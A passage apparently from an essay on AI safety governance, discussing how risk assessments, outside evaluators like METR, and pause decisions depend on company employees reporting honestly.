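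Much of the rest depends on people inside the company. They may decide which models and research a rule covers, as with Anthropic's own wait. They also write the risk assessments, which Mowshowitz thinks are useful only if a company respects the spirit of the exercise. He noted that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate one.

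Evaluators also depend on employees for information. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The six researchers can't read everything themselves, and engineers may keep quiet if they expect their managers to punish them for sharing.

A legal limit may also give employees a strong reason to conclude that a model is below the threshold, as Karnofsky described at Anthropic. This pressure could be worse if crossing the threshold led to a government order. But a company would lose less by reporting honestly if its rivals faced the same rule, and an evaluator could question a convenient conclusion.

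Pachocki's milestone also leaves the hardest judgment to people. Stein-Perlman pointed out that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. If every developer stopped at the same perplexity and one then announced a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, someone would have to decide whether it worked. The researchers who understood it best would probably work for a company waiting to restart.
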